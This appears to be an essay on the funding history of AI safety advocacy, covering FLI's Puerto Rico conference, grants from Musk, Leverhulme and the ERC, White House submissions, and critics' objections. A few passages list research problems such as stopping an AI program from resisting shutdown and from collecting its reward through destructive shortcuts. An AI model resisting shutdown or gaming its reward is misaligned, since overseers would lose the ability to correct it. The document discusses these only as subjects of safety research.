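AI safety advocates now argue openly about whether to build a mass movement, and some of their reasons apply to the earlier period. The best case against one is *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025 by the policy writer Anton Leicht. Leicht argues that members join a movement for vague ideas and specific demands, and judge it by whether it wins those demands. AI safety suits this badly because the useful policies keep changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, for example, would already have an unworkable demand. Members also cannot see progress, because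 nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction the way they can observe fewer road deaths after a good seat belt law.

He expects other causes, such as jobs or dislike of technology companies, to take over such a movement. He also thinks it would damage the field's credibility as a source of expert advice and its support among ordinary people. He argues that 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine. If donors had been organising the callers, the bill's defenders could have dismissed the calls.

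About half of this argument applies to 2005. The early advocates had very little expert credibility to lose and no public support to damage, so a failed campaign would have harmed them far less than it might now. But the problem with demands was worse then, because nobody could have told a member of a 2005 movement which laboratory to picket, or which law to support beyond perhaps Sherman's 5%. The campaign against killer robots passes Leicht's test because its demand stayed fixed and its members could count the governments that agreed. Leicht prefers small groups with narrow causes, and points to Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress on laws against sexual images of children.

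Those who want a broader base of support have attracted few people. Transformer reported that a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, after years of front-page news about AI. In a 2025 poll by the group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, as saying that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". If loss of control draws so few people now, it would have drawn very few in 2005.

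Supporters of a movement answer that advocates should start with what already worries people, such as jobs, surveillance and children, and then move on to loss of control. That approach may well work in 2026, but it was much less available to the early advocates, because in 2005 few people could point to anything AI had done to them. Autonomous weapons were one of the few exceptions, since drones were in the news and most people could picture them choosing their own targets.

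The only thing the early advocates had more of than their successors was time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade. Transformer notes that the campaign took twenty years, from its founding committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807, and that this would be too slow for anyone who expects general AI soon. People starting in 2000, or even in 2008, would have had enough time, though in 2008 Yudkowsky gave the decades a movement needs as a reason against building one. He has since changed his approach. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published a book for general readers, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley.

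## Funding choices from 2014 to 2017

In April 2014 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at Cambridge, had some start-up money from Tallinn but no research programme. By December 2015 its founders had won £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a charity the soap manufacturer William Lever created in his will. The European Research Council had rejected CSER's application, but in August 2015 it gave Bostrom €2 million. People who wanted to work on AI risk could now choose between several large funders, and some of the money had no connection with computing.

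The publicity came first. In April 2014 Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek used the release of the film *Transcendence* to argue in a short article that superintelligent machines deserved serious study. They wrote that AI's long-term effects would depend on whether anyone could control it at all, and that hardly anybody outside a few small nonprofits was working on this. None of the four had a technology fortune, and they didn't need one to publish an opinion piece. The early advocates could presumably have approached Russell years earlier, but editors were probably more interested in Hawking. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer.

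### The Puerto Rico conference

Tegmark had founded FLI that spring with Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, and two graduate students, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. One of its early events featured Wilczek and the Harvard geneticist George Church, according to *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*. The founders worked unpaid. The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) records 103 donations that year and no spending on fundraising.

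In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought 79 people to Puerto Rico for three days of talks. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included Russell, Norvig, DeepMind's three founders, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. The Singularity Institute could never have assembled such a committee. Five members of the 2009 panel attended. FLI kept journalists out and barred guests from repeating others' remarks without permission, so that professors could discuss human extinction without being quoted in the press.

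Tallinn alone paid for the conference. FLI spent about 5% of its $2.9 million budget for 2015 on conferences, mainly this one, so it probably cost no more than about $145,000. The meeting resembled the retreat that Russell had suggested to GiveWell less than a year earlier, and the researchers respected its hosts.

In *2015* (Conn, 2015), a review of FLI's year, Ariel Conn wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico conference, and that essentially everyone there signed an open letter calling for safety research. Conn worked with FLI and had reason to flatter it, but the letter eventually gathered more than 8,600 signatures, many from people who hadn't attended the conference.

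### What Musk's money paid for

At the end of the conference, Musk announced a $10 million gift to FLI for research grants. He said the letter had persuaded him, because so many leading researchers agreed that safety was important. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical work on AI, and the rest to subjects such as economics, law and ethics. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, roughly a sixth of the first round of grants.

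About 300 people applied, though FLI had worried that few would. They asked for a total of about $100 million, and reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to send full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). In July, FLI chose 37 projects, about one for every eight applicants, and could pay only about 7% of the total requested.

The $100 million is about thirty times what the AI safety field is thought to have spent that year. The figure overstates how many academics were worried about AI, since a first-stage application takes little work and professors tend to apply for any available grant. Dietterich had expected grants to attract academics this way, and he won $200,000 himself. Four other members of the 2009 panel (David Parkes, Selman, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman) also led winning projects, and the five projects received $824,950 in total.

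The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes the winners' plans. Dietterich wanted a program to detect situations its designers had not foreseen. It would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, then choose the most useful of those left, and ask people for help when it was unsure. Owain Evans, at Oxford, proposed to account for human weaknesses when a program infers people's preferences from their behaviour. A program that assumes people always act in their own interest will conclude that a procrastinator likes missing deadlines.

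Close supervision becomes slow and expensive as machines grow more capable. To address this, Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, proposed training a system to do what a human supervisor would have told it to do, without asking every time. This saves labour, but it is only safe if the system predicts the supervisor correctly, even in matters the supervisor barely understands.

None of these projects required belief in an imminent intelligence explosion, which may be why so many academics could apply. Other recipients came from neighbouring fields. Peter Asaro, a founder of the committee against robot weapons, won a grant to study legal liability. The political scientist Heather Roff won one for work on human control of weapons, and Wallach one for work on responsible innovation. The three received $433,892 in total, more than the $299,310 awarded to MIRI.

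### Was it still patronage?

The individual awards add up to $6.7 million, slightly less than the $7.1 million total FLI reports. About 89% went to people FLI listed at universities or research institutes. A technologist was therefore funding professors through a competition with expert reviewers, which is roughly how NSF awards grants.

Musk and FLI chose the subject without having to justify the choice to voters or a scientific society. The field was also so small that reviewers were often judging people FLI already knew. Thirteen of the 37 project leaders had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and their projects received half the money. The three largest grants went to Bostrom, who had spoken at the conference, and to Russell and Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at Padua, who had both helped to organise it. An outsider could reasonably wonder how open the competition had been, although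 all three were strong candidates and the other 24 project leaders had not attended.

The most important difference among the recipients was how much they depended on the donor's continued interest. If the donor had lost interest, Dietterich had a university salary and could have gone back to other research, while an institute that depended on donations would have had to dismiss people. By this measure, the grants were close to ordinary research funding for most of the professors, but much closer to patronage for MIRI and for Bostrom's team, which received $1.5 million for a joint centre with Cambridge.

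The tech elite still funded FLI's programme, but the programme spread the money among people who did not depend on it. Christiano's $50,000 grant was also small enough that the Singularity Institute could have made a similar one in 2011.

Rossi, then president of IJCAI, said the programme filled a gap in international research funding. She had just won a grant from it, but she also knew what other funding was available. Her remark supports the weak form of the common defence for the years just before 2015.

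### The European and British grants

The European Research Council gave Bostrom a grant after refusing one to CSER, which makes the two applications useful to compare. Bostrom applied as a single established scholar, asked for much less than CSER had, and chose a subject that regulators already argued about. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) describes that subject as finding something better than the "precautionary principle", the rule that people should hold back from a possibly dangerous technology until they understand it.

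One weakness of the rule is that the research needed to understand a danger can itself be dangerous, as when scientists make a virus more infectious to study it. Bostrom's team planned to develop a method for making decisions when people disagree about both the facts and the ethics, then try it on three cases, listed on CORDIS as geoengineering, biotechnology with military uses, and automation and machine intelligence.

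AI was therefore an accepted part of the work, so the grant meets the fourth test for a realistic alternative. It does so only narrowly, because much of the team's work was on other subjects. A progress report on CORDIS describes papers on near misses with nuclear war and natural threats to the biosphere, as well as Bostrom's argument that some future invention might wreck civilisation by default.

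The Leverhulme grant is a clearer example of a realistic alternative to funding from technologists and billionaires. According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), the trust had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", and people at CSER and a Cambridge humanities centre wrote the winning proposal. The new centre was to study AI itself, in both the short and the long term, and its announcement discussed machines more intelligent than people. *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) gave the centre's term as ten years. Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani were to lead it, with branches under Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Russell at Berkeley.

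The trust had existed since 1925 and Cambridge could have approached it at any time, but in 2008 the university had neither CSER nor a famous AI researcher willing to put his name to a proposal. CSER had also needed start-up money from Tallinn, so the best alternative to technology money depended partly on a very small amount of it.

The table compares the main grants that went to FHI or to the Cambridge-led centre. The conversions use approximate exchange rates from the time.

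| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount | In pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | FHI researchers | July 2015 | $1.8 million | £1.2 million |
| European Research Council | Bostrom at FHI | August 2015 | €2 million | £1.5 million |
| Leverhulme Trust | Cambridge-led centre | December 2015 | £10 million | £10 million |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | March 2017 | £1.6 million | £1.6 million |
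| Open Philanthropy | FHI | 2018 | Up to £13.3 million | £13.3 million |

These grants total £14.3 million up to the end of 2017, and technology fortunes supplied 20% of that. Adding the 2018 grant raises their share to 58%. Both percentages overstate the other funders' contribution to work on AI risk, because most of the European grant and part of Leverhulme's went to work on other questions.

The shares also depend on which recipients are included. If all of FLI's programme is counted, rather than only FHI's part, technology's share up to 2017 is about 43%. Including OpenAI would change the shares far more. Its backers, who included Musk, Thiel and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, pledged $1 billion when it started in December 2015, though they delivered far less. But OpenAI was set up to build advanced AI as well as to make it safe, so most of that pledge was not for studying AI risk.

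FHI became more dependent on technology money as its funding options grew. Technology fortunes supplied 60% to 80% of its main income before 2016, and 91% of the money from the four grants it won from 2015 to 2018, excluding Oxford's share of the Leverhulme funding.

FHI probably chose this funding for the freedom it allowed. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) says the first grant was mainly meant to increase FHI's reserves. According to Open Philanthropy, the 2018 money covered AI, biosecurity and broad questions of strategy. No research council would have given FHI so much to spend so freely. Sandberg recalls that staff could set up their own groups with wide autonomy, and that the institute grew to about 40 people. He also mentions a significant number of small donations from ordinary people who wrote to the university offering to help, which were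 welcome, but he doesn't count them among the major grants.

### The White House asks for advice

In 2016, thirteen years after Sherman's amendment, the White House's science office held a series of workshops on AI and invited written comments from the public. It received 161 (White House, 2016), including responses from MIRI, FHI and FLI. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) includes a selection of the comments, which shows how much the discussion had changed since 2003.

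FHI proposed four topics that it called "shovel ready", meaning that researchers could start at once:

- how to keep a learning program on course when people can rarely check its work
- how to stop a program from resisting when somebody tries to switch it off
- how to prevent it from collecting its reward by some destructive shortcut
- how to work out what people want when they don't always behave rationally.

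A programme officer could have turned this list into a call for proposals, and nobody could have written it in 2005. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public money for similar work so that researchers could start before there was a serious problem.

AAAI's reply was the most useful for anyone seeking a grant. AAAI told the White House that most researchers doubted Bostrom's picture of superintelligence and that false fears should not hold the field back. But it also called research on safer AI urgent and wanted the government to fund a new discipline, AI safety engineering. AAAI thought that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous machine. Early advocates would have disagreed, since an ordinary runaway machine doesn't plan around the people trying to stop it, but they could have done a good deal of relevant research under AAAI's description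 of the problem.

The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI depended on machines becoming sentient. Nate Soares of MIRI rejected that idea in a separate submission. Boeing's Manuel Beltran was gloomier than most of the safety groups and saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in general AI.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, cited OpenAI as evidence that technology entrepreneurs were already dealing with these questions. He was mainly arguing against alarm, but his example shows that the more Musk and others gave, the easier it was to argue that government funding was unnecessary. The advocates seem to have overlooked this drawback of private funding.

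In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, set out the government's position in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council expected general AI to be at least decades away. It concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy, because the government should do almost the same things whether or not those fears were justified. The council recommended addressing existing security, privacy and safety problems and investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

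The argument is convenient, and it works only if solving today's problems also prepares people for more capable machines. But the council had accepted the subject as suitable for public research, and MIRI called the result "very promising". As in 2003, the official recognition came without a dedicated budget.

### Who paid for AI ethics research

AI ethics researchers were organising in the same years. In December 2014, three weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, at a large AI conference in Montreal. They were concerned with programs already in use. A bank that trains a program on its past lending decisions, for instance, may teach it to repeat any discrimination in them. By 2016 Hardt was working at Google, which cited his research on bias in its own reply to the White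 House.

The White House held separate workshops on AI safety and control, in Pittsburgh on 28 June 2016, and on AI's social and economic effects, in New York on 7 July (Computing Community Consortium, 2016). The New York workshop was the beginning of the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched at New York University in November 2017. Crawford kept her job at Microsoft and Whittaker kept hers at Google, so two of the largest technology companies were in effect paying the founders' salaries. Data & Society, another New York institute concerned with the social effects of computing, had begun with a gift from Microsoft.

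The largest single sum came in January 2017, when five donors announced a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Its main beneficiaries were the MIT Media Lab and a Harvard centre that studies the internet.

| Donor | Amount | Main source of the fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Reid Hoffman | $10 million | LinkedIn |
| Omidyar Network | $10 million | eBay |
| Knight Foundation | $5 million | Newspapers |
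| Hewlett Foundation | $1 million | Hewlett-Packard |
| Jim Pallotta | $1 million | Investment |

Computing and internet fortunes supplied $21 million, or 78% of the total. Hoffman was also one of OpenAI's first backers. AI ethics researchers therefore also received some technology money, although they had more support from ordinary foundations and more of them had university posts they could rely on.

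The Knight Foundation's $5 million is the most interesting part of the fund for the early advocates' history, because the foundation's fortune came from newspapers and it was willing to pay for work on AI's effects on society by 2017. No application to the foundation from an early advocate has turned up, and the fund's priorities, such as fairness and the spread of news online, had little to do with superintelligence. But FLI was nearby in the same city, and some of its founders worked at the same universities as the fund's beneficiaries, so a joint project would at least have been easy to discuss.

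### Who was invited

The caption of the Future of Life Institute's group photograph from Puerto Rico lists all 79 participants. They were more varied than critics might expect. Besides AI researchers and staff from FHI and MIRI, they included economists, the law professor Ryan Calo, the consumer protection lawyer David Vladeck, and Boden, who had signed the British principles calling robots "simply tools". Wallach and the philosopher James Moor represented machine ethics.

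Neither Barocas nor Hardt was there, and none of the guests appears to have come from a civil rights group or a trade union. Neither discrimination nor surveillance had its own session. The session on law, whose panel included Google's chief lawyer, covered self-driving cars, liability, weapons and how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers". These topics were natural for people who mostly build AI or worry about its distant future, but they left out the people existing systems were already harming.

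FLI held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. The guests, whom *The New York Times* called the "heavy hitters of A.I.", included Musk, Bostrom, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, according to the Wikipedia article *Future of Life Institute*. All three of CSER's founders spoke or sat on panels (CSER 2017), and FHI and the new Leverhulme centre also sent people.

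By then the organisers had also included people from advocacy groups. Anthony Romero, the director of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Steve Goose, who ran Human Rights Watch's work on arms, joined a panel on governance. The participants drew up principles that covered privacy and shared prosperity as well as superintelligence. But the gathering was still private, and people who had not been invited were bound to question the guests' right to write principles for everyone.

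### Decisions that could have gone otherwise

Inviting Barocas and Hardt to the Puerto Rico conference would have been the cheapest change. At about $1,800 per guest, two more places would have added less than $4,000. They might have refused, and one meeting would not have made them allies. But they were also trying to make machine learning systems behave as people intended, and FLI's open letter was general enough for them to sign.

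The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could also have asked for research on bias. None of the titles of the 37 projects mentions bias, discrimination or surveillance. When FLI announced the winners, it still had $4 million of the Musk-backed programme to allocate, and planned to spend it on whichever areas proved most promising. A tenth of that would have paid for two projects the size of Dietterich's. The National Science and Technology Council later gave a good technical reason for such a choice, which is that engineers in both fairness and safety try to prevent unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that it is unlikely. Instead, FLI devoted its next round of grants, in 2018, to the safety of general AI.

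Musk and Open Philanthropy could have sent the money through AAAI, which Dietterich had recommended in 2014 as an organiser of meetings on safety. The money would still have come from the same donors, but a scientific society would have chosen the reviewers and explained the programme to its members. AAAI would probably have spent more on near-term problems and less on Bostrom's work, so donors who feared extinction had a reason to prefer FLI.

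MIRI and the other groups could have joined AI ethics researchers in asking the White House for measures such as a shared research fund or independent testing of systems before companies sold them. Instead, MIRI recommended against broad regulation in its submission and asked for technical research. There is no evidence that a donor wanted MIRI to take this position. In hindsight, a joint request looks like a missed chance, though in 2016 nobody knew what such regulation should require.

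FHI's choice in 2018 is harder to judge. It could have accepted part of Open Philanthropy's offer and applied for more grants like the European one. The Oxford Martin School announced £6 million of the £13.3 million as a firm commitment and the rest as money for recruiting staff. FHI never managed to spend a large part of the money, so a smaller gift might have reduced its research only slightly. But the same overworked faculty office would have had to handle any additional European grants, which involved much more paperwork per pound.

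### Funding in 2026

Governments now fund work on AI risk directly. In 2023, Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute with an initial £100 million. The institute employs its own researchers and funds outside ones. The same year, the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme on the safety of learning systems, with Open Philanthropy supplying part of the money.

Private funding still comes mostly from computing. Moskovitz remains the field's largest donor through Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute had no paid leadership in 2015 and now has more than 35 full-time staff. Most of its wealth came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The AI companies also employ many safety researchers. A young researcher who wants to avoid technology money can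 now apply to a government institute or a university, but one who wants to start an independent organisation will probably still have to ask a technologist for funding.

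## How much of the later hostility other backers could have prevented

Critics of the AI risk community have published their reasons, so one can check whether each reason depended on who paid the early advocates. A change of backer could not have prevented objections that would stand regardless of who paid. A realistic alternative might have removed other objections, but the critics who raised them might have stayed hostile for different reasons. The evidence is therefore enough to set limits on how much hostility was avoidable, but not to give a single figure.

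### What five critics' texts object to

Gebru's 2022 essay in *Wired*, which named Thiel, Tallinn and Musk among the movement's billionaires, is one of the best known attacks. She explained her objections at more length in a 2023 conversation with Torres, which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* She called the concern about AI catastrophe a "secular religion" that suits billionaires because it gives them a grand task without requiring them to give up their wealth or treat their workers better. She objected to the "homogeneous group of people" who had appointed themselves to save humanity. She also complained that OpenAI talked about utopia while workers in Kenya were filtering ChatGPT's disturbing output.

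In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one overlapping movement. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the push for general AI back through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can design proper safety tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru's institute, DAIR, adds on its web page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that people in the movement use the language of safety to evade accountability.

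In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a close community that sustains itself through web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They write that it gained sudden influence from outside money, especially from the FTX Future Fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Interviewed for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that some computer science professors used the fund's grants to buy time off from teaching without looking into the ideology behind the money. She also argued that policymakers who spend time on speculative risks neglect problems they could solve now.

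In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to a statement on extinction risk that many leaders of AI companies had signed. They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once, but if the danger depends on some future breakthrough, harms already happening deserve priority. They distrusted companies that wanted both to profit from the technology and to be trusted to contain it, and they wanted more influence for people the statement's organisers had left out.

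The shortest of the five is a comment by Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google. Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI, which in March 2023 published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter cited a paper Mitchell had co-written. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted a story that "benefits the supporters of FLI", and that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people didn't have.

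### What would have changed with other backers

These texts give five main grounds for hostility. The table gives a rough judgement of what would have happened to each if the early advocates had relied on backers other than technologists. The verdict "Goes" is generous, because it assumes the advocates would also have avoided the billionaires who arrived later.

| Ground | Texts that give it | Research council | Foundation with no technology fortune | Public campaign | Small donors |
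|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | 4 of 5 | Goes | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Which harms they study | 5 of 5 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Who is included | 3 of 5 | Weakens | Weakens | Goes | Stays |
| What advocates and donors believe | 3 of 5 | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Closeness to AI companies | 4 of 5 | Weakens | Weakens | Goes | Weakens |

Critics would have complained about neglected harms whoever funded the advocates. A funder could have prevented the complaint only by moving the advocates to another subject, which fails the fourth test for a realistic alternative. A research council might have softened the complaint by insisting on some work with existing machines, as NSF did with the Andersons.

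Later government support didn't remove this complaint either. When Britain held an international AI Safety Summit in November 2023, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber objected that the organisers' idea of safety ignored people who had lost state benefits or been refused asylum because of faulty systems. AlgorithmWatch lists a British alignment project, backed by several governments, alongside Open Philanthropy's grants as examples of money going to the wrong priority. These cases are imperfect evidence because technologists had by then been funding people to warn governments about AI for two decades, and a critic could say the governments had merely adopted the billionaires' concerns.

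Other backers could not have changed what the advocates believed, because much of it predated their funding. Transhumanism was an organised movement by the early 1990s, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were discussing it before either had an institute. Public funding might even have given critics of transhumanism more to object to. The European Union paid FHI to study human enhancement, which Gebru and Torres connect with eugenics, while Thiel and Tallinn paid the Singularity Institute to work on AI.

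One reply to Torres is that the offending ideas are common in universities. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* suggests that Torres may really be objecting to analytic ethics, a branch of philosophy full of repugnant thought experiments. If so, an advocate with a conventional philosophy post could have faced much the same attack. But the reply doesn't address Torres's objection to racist and other discriminatory attitudes among the movement's leading figures, some of whom a more cautious funder might have avoided.

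In theory, the complaint about money is the one other backers could most easily have prevented. Research councils publish their grants, so their funding would also have met Ahmed's demand for disclosure. She said she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. But advocates who had other backers don't seem to have turned technologists away. FHI, for one, came to depend even more on technology money after it won its European grant.

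Other backers might have prevented some of the hostility over the advocates' closeness to AI companies. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, repeat the account that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. An institute without Thiel could not have made that introduction, though DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere. Some people inside the movement make a similar argument about the $30 million that Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI. They think OpenAI would otherwise have raised money from others, or slightly earlier than it did. The argument is plausible for both companies, but it does not answer critics who object that the advocates helped at all.

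By this count, two of the five grounds for hostility would have remained whoever the backer was, so other support could have removed three at most. It would have removed fewer if the new backer also had to pay salaries. Only a public campaign would have ended the complaints about inclusion and company ties, and the campaign against autonomous weapons offered the early advocates an audience but no money. An advocate who joined it might have kept taking Thiel's money. Among backers with enough money, a research council or a foundation could have removed one ground and weakened two others. Small donors could not have supported the institute at all.

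Other backers might have prevented none of the later hostility. A public grant on the scale of the Andersons' would have left Thiel and Tallinn as major donors, and critics could have written much the same essays. But other backers would probably have prevented some of it, mainly because an early public or academic partner might have made the community less closed.

### Why the early choices mattered later

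AI ethics was barely an organised field when the early advocates were choosing their backers. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal development of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when companies and governments were adopting AI systems. Individuals could object earlier, as Hughes did in 2012, but there was not yet a research community for the Singularity Institute to alienate. The institute's choices could only affect that community later, through the reputation, donors and habits that resulted from them.

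Gebru's recollections support this timing. In the Truthdig conversation, she recalled someone telling her about an effective altruism conference more than ten years earlier. Thiel had given the main speech and said that people who wanted to save the world needed to work on AI, which she thought was ridiculous. But effective altruism had put her off before Thiel came into it, because its talk of using data to decide where to give sounded abstract and detached from real communities. She also said that such people were then "fringe" and that an AI researcher could avoid them.

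She became much angrier when Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, and wrote a long letter about it that she kept to herself. In her account, the change was that people with these ideas came to control the field's money and its leading companies. Torres's reference article *TESCREAL* similarly dates the movement's enormous influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015, by which time the period of the early advocates was over.

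Some of the later grievances had nothing to do with early funding. Google forced Gebru out after asking her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, other critics asked why he had not spoken up for her. Gebru complained that he had also called her concerns minuscule compared with his own. Hinton was a university researcher and then a Google employee, and neither MIRI nor FHI had funded his career.

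Still, critics do cite the early donors. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular version of Gebru and Torres's paper, puts Thiel and Tallinn beside MIRI. The guide's data also list the Singularity Institute and its Summits. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, calls the discussion of existential risk from AI "substantially Peter Thiel-funded". That would have been an exaggeration even in the institute's early years, when Thiel supplied at most 40% of its known donations, and it was badly out of date once Moskovitz was giving hundreds of millions. But the claim is good evidence of a lasting reputation, since people still associate the whole subject with a donor who stopped mattering long ago.

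But the early donors are a small part of the complaint about money. Jaiswal lists eight current or former billionaires from the TESCREAL paper: Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and Marc Andreessen. Only Thiel and Tallinn were important donors to the early advocates. Gebru and Torres put the group's contributions to the movement at tens of billions of dollars. Thiel's foundation and Tallinn have together given MIRI about $3.3 million, or roughly 0.03% of even $10 billion. Without these two, the critics could still have cited the other six billionaires and nearly all of the money.

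If Thiel and Tallinn had not been involved from the start, some of the other wealthy backers might have stayed away. Musk's first large gift for AI safety went to FLI, which Tallinn had co-founded. But Moskovitz came to AI safety through GiveWell and Bankman-Fried through effective altruism, so neither needed Thiel's example.

The community's habits are harder to trace than its donors. Ahmed remembered the community at Berkeley as tightly clustered, and often met people who told her they disagreed with some of its ideas but liked the company. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) found the same pattern in co-authorship records, with more than 80% of collaborations staying within either safety or ethics. This separation involves both communities, so the habits of one can't fully explain it. But an institute that published on its own website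 and relied on sympathetic donors had little need of outside colleagues, whereas NSF might have required a university partner and review by specialists.

### What people inside AI safety regret

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 people in the field about its mistakes between March 2023 and February 2024. Their regrets overlap with the critics' complaints:

- Eight thought the field was too insular. Two of them concentrated on its poor relations with AI ethics researchers.
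- Five thought the existence of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic was probably bad.
- Three thought the field was too close to these companies.
- Three thought it had long neglected the public and government policy.

Adam Gleave, one of the two who raised AI ethics, pointed out that the groups often want the same things, such as independent audits and tests that a system must pass before release. Stopping a language model from producing toxic text is also good practice for aligning a more powerful one. Daniel Filan said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

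The mistakes listed in the write-up don't include taking money from Thiel or Tallinn, but this is only weak evidence that insiders don't regret it. The interviewer chose people partly for variety and partly because they were easy to find, and nobody from MIRI was available, although its staff would know the most about the early choices. The counts are also minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview.

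Two of the explanations suggest that other backers would have met resistance. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because people in the field wanted to work only with like-minded people. Jamie Bernardi blamed the neglect of policy partly on a general mistrust of governments. Advocates with these attitudes might have taken a public grant and still avoided the people they were supposed to meet through it. FHI's experience is slightly more encouraging, since Oxford made it accept outsiders on its appointment panels.

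### Replies and the critics' answers

Defenders can reply that AI ethics groups also took technology money, from donors such as Hoffman and Omidyar. This shows that accepting a technologist's money doesn't by itself make people hostile to one another, and it weakens objections based only on the source of the money.

Critics reasonably answer that donors like the message of AI risk because it leaves their power alone. Billionaires can fund research on a distant catastrophe without changing anything about their own companies, whereas research on labour or discrimination may criticise those companies. Gebru's departure from Google shows what can happen when it does. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society told Hendrix that the critics also lack their opponents' money, attention and coherence. But the critics' answer fits some donors better than others. It fits Tallinn less well, because he thought the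 danger he was funding research into might kill him.

A stronger reply is that advocates with other backers might have achieved much less. Campos and Schiff observe that almost all the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and that their signatures did much to make it a major news story. They attribute this to the movement's unusual ties to the industry. A group that had spent ten years on small NSF grants would probably have had better relations with academics but no such access to chief executives.

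Many critics would have welcomed a poorer and more obscure movement. Torres told Hendrix that without the TESCREAL ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about general AI now. If that is right, such a movement would have avoided hostility because critics would have had nothing to object to. The advocates would hardly have counted this as a success, since they wanted people to act on the danger. The upper limit of three grounds includes hostility avoided in this way, so it overstates how much better relations could have been between two communities of the same size and influence.

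Campos and Schiff also criticize the ties. They think AI ethics researchers were more natural allies than the industry, and that relying on a few rich donors exposed the movement to scandals such as Bankman-Fried's. But they trace the original disagreement to which problems each side thought mattered most. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), financial interests contribute to the divide, but blaming them alone would be simplistic. Both accounts fit the table, where the dispute over harms remains whoever the backer is.

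### How far published reasons can be trusted

Published criticism may understate how much critics resent the money. Metcalf and Jenna Burrell, who edited the journal issue in which the Ahmed and TESCREAL papers appeared, said that reviewers elsewhere had discouraged several of their contributors from writing about power or being so negative about the community. Published criticism could also overstate the resentment, since a list of billionaires is easier to explain to readers than a dispute about how to weigh future lives.

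The five texts come from the more outspoken critics, and *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) argues that the picture of two opposed camps is misleading. Many researchers work on both kinds of problem or ignore the quarrel. Counting texts also doesn't measure strength of feeling, since one personal insult may do more damage than a paper on funding.

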